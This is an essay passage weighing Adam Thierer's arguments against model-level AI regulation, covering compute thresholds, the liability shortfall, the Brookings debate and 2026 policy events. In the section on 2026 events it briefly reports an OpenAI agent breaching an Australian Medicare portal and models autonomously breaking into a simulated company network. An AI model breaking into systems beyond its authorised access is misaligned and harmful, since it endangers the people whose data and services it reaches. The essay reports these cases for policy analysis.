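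The California committee had noted that models trained with 10^25 operations might one day be dangerous, or that those trained with 10^26 might be harmless, and the bill let a state body revise the compute figure starting in 2027. But the bill covered a newly trained model only if it also cost more than $100 million to train, and only the legislature could change that requirement. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 1.7 × 10^25 cost about $17 million at the same prices. The bill would not have covered the cheaper model even if the state had lowered the compute figure.

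Efficiency gains also strengthen Thierer's warning about surveillance. After five years of gains at the same rate, the capability would take about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which a single chip performing 10^15 operations a second could complete in five months. Nobody knows whether the gains will continue that long. If they do, regulators could prevent people from obtaining the capability only by monitoring an enormous number of people, and a rule on large training runs would at most delay its spread.

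A model-level rule can use a different trigger, however. An earlier version of SB 1047 also covered any model that matched the benchmark results of one trained with 10^26 operations, but legislators replaced that clause with the cost test, as AEI noted. Because the original clause depended on what a model could do, it would have kept up with efficiency gains. A government could also use compute only to decide which models need testing, and let the results determine what the developer must do next. But officials can't test a model before it exists, so they can control its release more easily than its training.

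The arithmetic is therefore an argument against fixing a computing threshold in a statute. Thierer would also oppose a capability test, because he objects to any limit on capabilities, but he would have to rely on his other arguments.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the federal government acted against particular models without any threshold or new AI law. Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under a US export-control order. Officials in Washington had changed their attitude since the Mythos announcement in April. According to Bullock, officials who had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI began to talk about balancing innovation and safety, and even considered mandatory rules like those of the Food and Drug Administration. The White House also called for a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test frontier models'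 offensive cyber capabilities before release.

Thierer and Neil Chilson, his co-author on AI licensing in 2023, criticised the order in a post on June 14. They disagreed with Anthropic about regulation but thought the intervention "horrible for the broader AI ecosystem", according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*. They warned that companies would delay new models and the public would lose useful tools if the government kept using its export powers in an "arbitrary, unexplained" way. They compared the power to a sword of Damocles hanging over every laboratory, "with no indication when it might drop or why". By November a successor model, Fable 5.2, was publicly available.

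In 2023, Thierer warned that export controls needed careful targeting and could punish American companies more than foreign adversaries. The episode fits that warning. It also complicates his preference for existing law, because the government used powers it already had to restrict two frontier models. Government can therefore restrict such models without a new statute written for them.

Supporters of model-level rules can use the same complaint to argue for a law. If the problem is that nobody knows when or why the government will act, Congress could specify the evidence officials need, require them to give reasons, set a deadline for their decision and let the company appeal. Thierer could reply that officials would use a permanent process more often, as he thinks happened with environmental reviews. That fear is reasonable, but companies now face the restriction without these safeguards.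 His strongest objections to the order concern its secrecy and unpredictability, and a well-drafted statute could fix both.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence, introduced in September 2026, goes much further than a settled process for reviewing models. It would pause AI development indefinitely, create a new cabinet department, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. Thierer and Nicholas Thielman, writing for R Street, call its provisions some of the most radical in the history of American legislation and predict that it would damage economic growth, national security and freedom of speech.

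They also accuse Sanders of contradicting himself. Earlier that year he had proposed that the public take a 50 percent stake in frontier AI companies, and that a sovereign wealth fund use AI's economic benefits to "improve the lives of all of us". A pause would shrink the profits meant to pay for this. Thierer and Thielman suggest the real purpose may be government control of the technology and the firms that develop it.

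But someone can want the public to share in the profits from today's AI and also want to stop companies from building something they might not be able to control. The 2023 pause letter gave the usual reason for stopping, which is that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. A person who holds that view would accept a smaller fund in exchange for a pause.

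Thierer's arguments from 2023 apply much more strongly to this bill than to SB 1047. A pause would block good uses along with bad ones, and the longer it lasted, the easier efficiency gains would make it for small, hard-to-find groups to develop the forbidden capabilities. The sponsors address rival states by directing the administration to seek international agreements, but until other countries agreed, the pause would bind only companies subject to American law.

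Thierer and Thielman put the economic stakes at $10.3 trillion, the projected investment in AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032. That figure gives some idea of what a long pause could cost, but whether the pause would be worth it also depends on how likely a catastrophe is without one.

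## Whether frontier risks can be handled case by case

Nobody can estimate the likelihood of the worst catastrophes from past experience, because such an event might leave no one to learn from it. In his June 2023 study, Thierer quotes Nick Bostrom's conclusion that our approach to existential risks "cannot be one of trial-and-error", and he reserves the word "existential" for threats to humanity's survival. Permissionless innovation depends on trial and error, which works only if the damage is small enough for people to survive and the legal system to remedy.

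Thierer answers that the precautionary principle is not automatically the right default either. He cites Bostrom's own view that stopping technology would require "something close to a cessation of inventive activity everywhere in the world". Bostrom proposed a narrower approach called differential technological development, in which governments would slow the most dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect people. He admitted that this would be hard, but thought it worth trying, if only to buy time.

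In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung and colleagues put the objection in more practical terms by describing three problems. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes only after release. Developers cannot reliably keep a released model from causing harm, because users keep finding ways around the safeguards. And models can spread quickly, through open release or theft, to people no regulator can reach. This last problem is especially serious for after-the-fact remedies, because although Tesla could update nearly all of its recalled cars, nobody can recall a model file once thousands of strangers have copied it.

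A model could overwhelm case-by-case enforcement without threatening humanity's survival. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, imagines AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. If the law acted only on uses, the police would have to respond to each fraud, while the developer might face no consequences. If the agents continued at that rate and each case took ten hours to investigate, the police would need 12,500 investigators working eight hours every day to keep up. A single change to the model might prevent most of the frauds.

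Ball, who thanks Thierer in his acknowledgements, opposes a central AI regulator and expects after-the-fact enforcement to remain the main way of policing crimes committed with AI. But he thinks it is "fundamentally unjust" to leave the whole burden to the police and taxpayers when the developer could prevent much of the harm.

### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

Thierer could reply that victims should sue the developer. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company a reason to be careful, but only up to the amount it can pay. If *p* is the probability of an accident, the company's expected payment is

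*p* × min(harm, assets),

where "min" means the smaller of the two amounts. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this shortfall in 1986 as the "judgment proof problem".

Suppose an accident would cause $100 billion of harm, the developer has $10 billion in assets, and the chance of an accident in a given year is 1 percent. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer's expected payment is only $100 million. Now suppose a safeguard costing $300 million a year would cut the chance to 0.2 percent. It would prevent $800 million of expected harm a year, well above its cost. But it would reduce the developer's expected payment by only $80 million, so a company that considered only its liability would not buy it.

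That calculation assumes the courts work perfectly. If victims had an even chance of proving the developer responsible, the safeguard would save the company only $40 million.

Companies have other reasons to be careful, including their reputations and the consciences of their staff. The largest developers also own far more than $10 billion, and a company with over $100 billion in assets would face the full cost in this example. But it could not pay in full for a harm larger than its assets, and after an existential catastrophe there would be no court to sue in. Congress could reduce the shortfall by making developers carry insurance. This would also give insurers a reason to inspect developers' safeguards, but it would itself be a rule that applies before any harm occurs.

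### The Brookings exchange

In September 2023 Thierer debated these risks with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Gillian Hadfield, a lawyer and economist who had co-written the paper with Anderljung. In the transcript, Brookings' *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), the three agree more than their positions would suggest.

Thierer repeated his case for regulating outcomes and doubted that other countries would cooperate with limits on computing power. He said China had 227 of the world's top 500 supercomputers, compared with 118 in the United States. The United Arab Emirates had just released Falcon-180B, which he said had overtaken Meta's Llama as the most powerful open model. He argued that Washington might be able to control Meta but not a developer in the Emirates.

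Hendrycks replied that the list presumably counted machines built on ordinary processors, which matter little for AI. American companies dominated the market for the graphics chips that train frontier models, so the United States had real leverage. He conceded that computing power is an input, but said it "strongly predicts the outputs". He also said that each developer might prefer to spend more on safety but fears that a less careful rival would then overtake it, a problem that existing law does little to solve. Hendrycks thought developers needed common standards and a referee.

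Hadfield agreed with Thierer that agencies and courts already had useful powers, and that it was too early for licences. She was more worried that government no longer knew what the leading companies were building. She and two colleagues had proposed a national register of the largest models. A developer would disclose a model's size, training data, known capabilities and test results, and nobody could sell or buy the services of an unregistered model. Government could also act later by withdrawing a registration.

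Thierer said in passing that he was "all right with certain types of registration" and that he would not argue against transparency, though trade secrets and security would limit it. He rejected Hadfield's claim about limited visibility, saying he could think of no technology that people had studied more thoroughly before it was widely distributed. The internet, by contrast, had caught lawmakers off guard in 1996, he said.

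Hadfield has the stronger argument on this last point, because an official could read thousands of articles about AI without learning what a particular unreleased model did in its developer's tests. But the two were close on registration. A register applies to a model before anyone uses it, so Thierer was already willing in 2023 to accept at least a mild rule that applies to models before they are used.

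### The dangers of regulating, and the limits of a model's safety

Thierer's strongest reply to Bostrom is that attempts to prevent a catastrophe can cause one. Besides the global surveillance he fears, Thierer discusses Stuxnet, a computer virus, probably made by the United States and Israel, that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. It also infected systems outside Iran, and he thinks it is unclear how much it slowed the Iranian programme. Governments might attack a rival's AI facilities in the same way and start a wider conflict. Restrictions could also delay technologies that protect people against other dangers.

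Thierer would rely on constant communication between governments and developers, smaller coalitions of countries, and soft law. He admits that more dialogue sounds like a "clichéd and unsatisfying solution". Still, professional norms can cross borders without a treaty, and he believes soft law may sometimes be the only option.

The danger of war is a good reason not to use force to impose a worldwide ban, but it gives little reason to oppose a domestic requirement to test models, which involves no foreign sabotage and delays useful products much less than a ban. Soft law also leaves Hendrycks's problem unsolved, because a company that follows a costly voluntary standard can lose business to one that ignores it.

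The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a different reply in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). A model asked to write a persuasive email often lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a swindler, because the text may be harmless and the danger may lie in a link the sender adds later. They conclude that defenders should put much of their effort outside the model, for instance into email filters. The same reasoning applies to biology, where a company that sells viral material can check its customers regardless of which model they consulted.

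This argument is persuasive when the harm depends on information the model doesn't have, such as whether someone will add a malicious link to an email it wrote. It is less persuasive when an AI agent carries out the harmful act itself. If an agent breaks into a hospital's network, the harm doesn't depend on such a missing detail, and the developer may be able to measure the agent's ability to do this before release.

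### What happened in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that these two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded. The test was easier than a real attack in some respects, since there were no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, but someone who stole a copy of a model might do the same.

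These results weaken the claim that frontier risks are only theoretical. Thierer asks critics for proof, and a test like this can provide some before anyone is harmed.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, 2026). In one respect the case supports Thierer's argument, since the error was survivable and people can learn from it. But the Australian government did not hear about the breach until September. Officials cannot respond to incidents they don't know about, so even Thierer's approach depends on prompt reporting.

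The evidence on biology is more reassuring. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This supports Thierer's suspicion that people overestimate what a model's knowledge lets a user do. However, the trial tested only novices using mid-2025 models, so it cannot show how much newer models would help a novice, or how much any model would help a trained biologist.

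The security firm VulnCheck reported that more than 100,000 software flaws were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and credited AI with most of the increase. Attackers exploited about 1.4 percent of them, roughly the same share as before, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The steady share suggests that attackers do not exploit most of the flaws AI finds. But because the total more than doubled, the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled, from less than 700 to about 1,400.

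The evidence for rules on AI models is now strongest for cyberattacks. The case for similar rules on biological risks depends more on forecasts.

### Thierer's exceptions and his testimony to Congress

In the 2023 study, Thierer keeps his exceptions for autonomous weapons and some automated policing, this time naming pervasive facial recognition. He calls the weapons' dangers "tangible, irreversible and catastrophic", and adds that officials can track a drone because it is a physical object, unlike the code behind a superintelligent system. But an AI-assisted attack on a power grid or a man-made pandemic could also be irreversible and catastrophic. By those criteria, these dangers differ from those of autonomous weapons only in being less tangible, and tests of frontier models can make them more so.

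Thierer (2025) went further in testimony to a House subcommittee that September. He asked Congress to preempt state regulation of frontier laboratories and models, and said that NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) "should oversee frontier model safety and security issues". He said Congress could give them more authority and money, and could also consider "light-touch" federal rules on AI safety, including transparency requirements or tailored liability rules, if those rules passed a strict cost-benefit test.

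States would keep their general laws and could still punish harmful uses within their borders. Thierer called the distinction between development and use "a useful way" to divide federal and state roles. He would allow exceptions. Congress might leave states some power over development, and any before-the-fact rules against algorithmic discrimination would have to be federal.

Much of this concerns who should regulate, and is compatible with a federal government that does very little. "Oversee" could mean anything from publishing voluntary guidance to blocking a release. But Thierer prefers federal oversight partly because federal officials have technical expertise and classified intelligence that could be relevant to AI safety. Those advantages matter most if officials assess what a model can do before someone misuses it. The testimony therefore departs from the slogan about regulating outcomes,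 though it fits his older view that good evidence can overcome the presumption in favour of a technology.

The order in which Congress acts would matter a great deal. As a precedent, Thierer cites the statute that stops states from adding to federal requirements for medical devices, but the FDA has its own requirements for those devices. If Congress displaced state rules on frontier models and never wrote federal ones, developers would be subject only to general law, with the gap in liability that the $100 billion example illustrates.

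In November 2026, after the midterm elections, Thierer wrote for R Street that a Democratic Congress was unlikely to pass comprehensive AI legislation and would concentrate on investigations and subpoenas. He expected states to keep adding laws, including a new class of mandates for robots. If he is right, laws such as California's SB 53 will remain in place, and so will the state oversight of frontier developers that he wanted Congress to end.

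His November forecast does not mention the accord that President Trump had signed with six AI companies on September 29. The accord is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected that companies would decide the scope of their own oversight. In December the White House said the companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and it set a January deadline for minimum standards (Reuters (2026), *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

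The accord resembles the soft law that Thierer recommends, which includes audits that government encourages but does not require. At the Brookings event he called the idea that such commitments are voluntary a "fun fiction", because a "sword of Damocles" hangs over companies that make them to the White House, but he added that "some of that's okay". In June 2026 he used the same image to condemn the export-control order against Anthropic. The two views are compatible if his objection is to secret and unexplained threats. Yet such soft law depends on officials' discretion, and a company has no statute to appeal to if officials change their demands.

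### Rules for companies

The accord's main terms apply to companies, which suggests an alternative to regulating models or uses. Ball argues that a model is a poor unit for regulation because developers now change their models almost weekly. Thresholds based on training also missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from training after the main run. A rule for the company could cover its security and research practices and all its models, including those it uses only internally.

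Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan develop the idea in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), suggesting that a company's spending on AI research could determine whether the rules apply. Such a rule would spare small firms, which addresses one of Thierer's regular complaints, and would cover experiments on unreleased models. But a small company may build a dangerous model cheaply, and people outside any regulated company can obtain copies of a model.

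In his own paper, Ball proposes making the system voluntary. Government would authorise competing private bodies to certify developers that met a high standard of care, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over what their users did. Competition might keep the standards practical and make it harder for any one interest group to capture the system. Government could intervene if the private bodies became too lenient.

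However, the gap between harm and assets also weakens this bargain. In the earlier example, the developer's expected payment was $100 million a year. If a user's misuse caused the accident, protection from the resulting lawsuits would be worth at most that much to the developer, so it would not accept a standard that required the $300 million safeguard. Protection from smaller and more frequent lawsuits, such as those over the frauds Ball discusses, might make up the difference, but then the developer's incentive to prevent a catastrophe would depend on how often its model caused lesser harms.

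Congress could avoid this by requiring the largest developers to follow the standard. Thierer opposes such before-the-fact rules by default, but this one could still let companies choose the size and design of their models, and so avoid much of the "micromanaging from above" that he objected to at Brookings.
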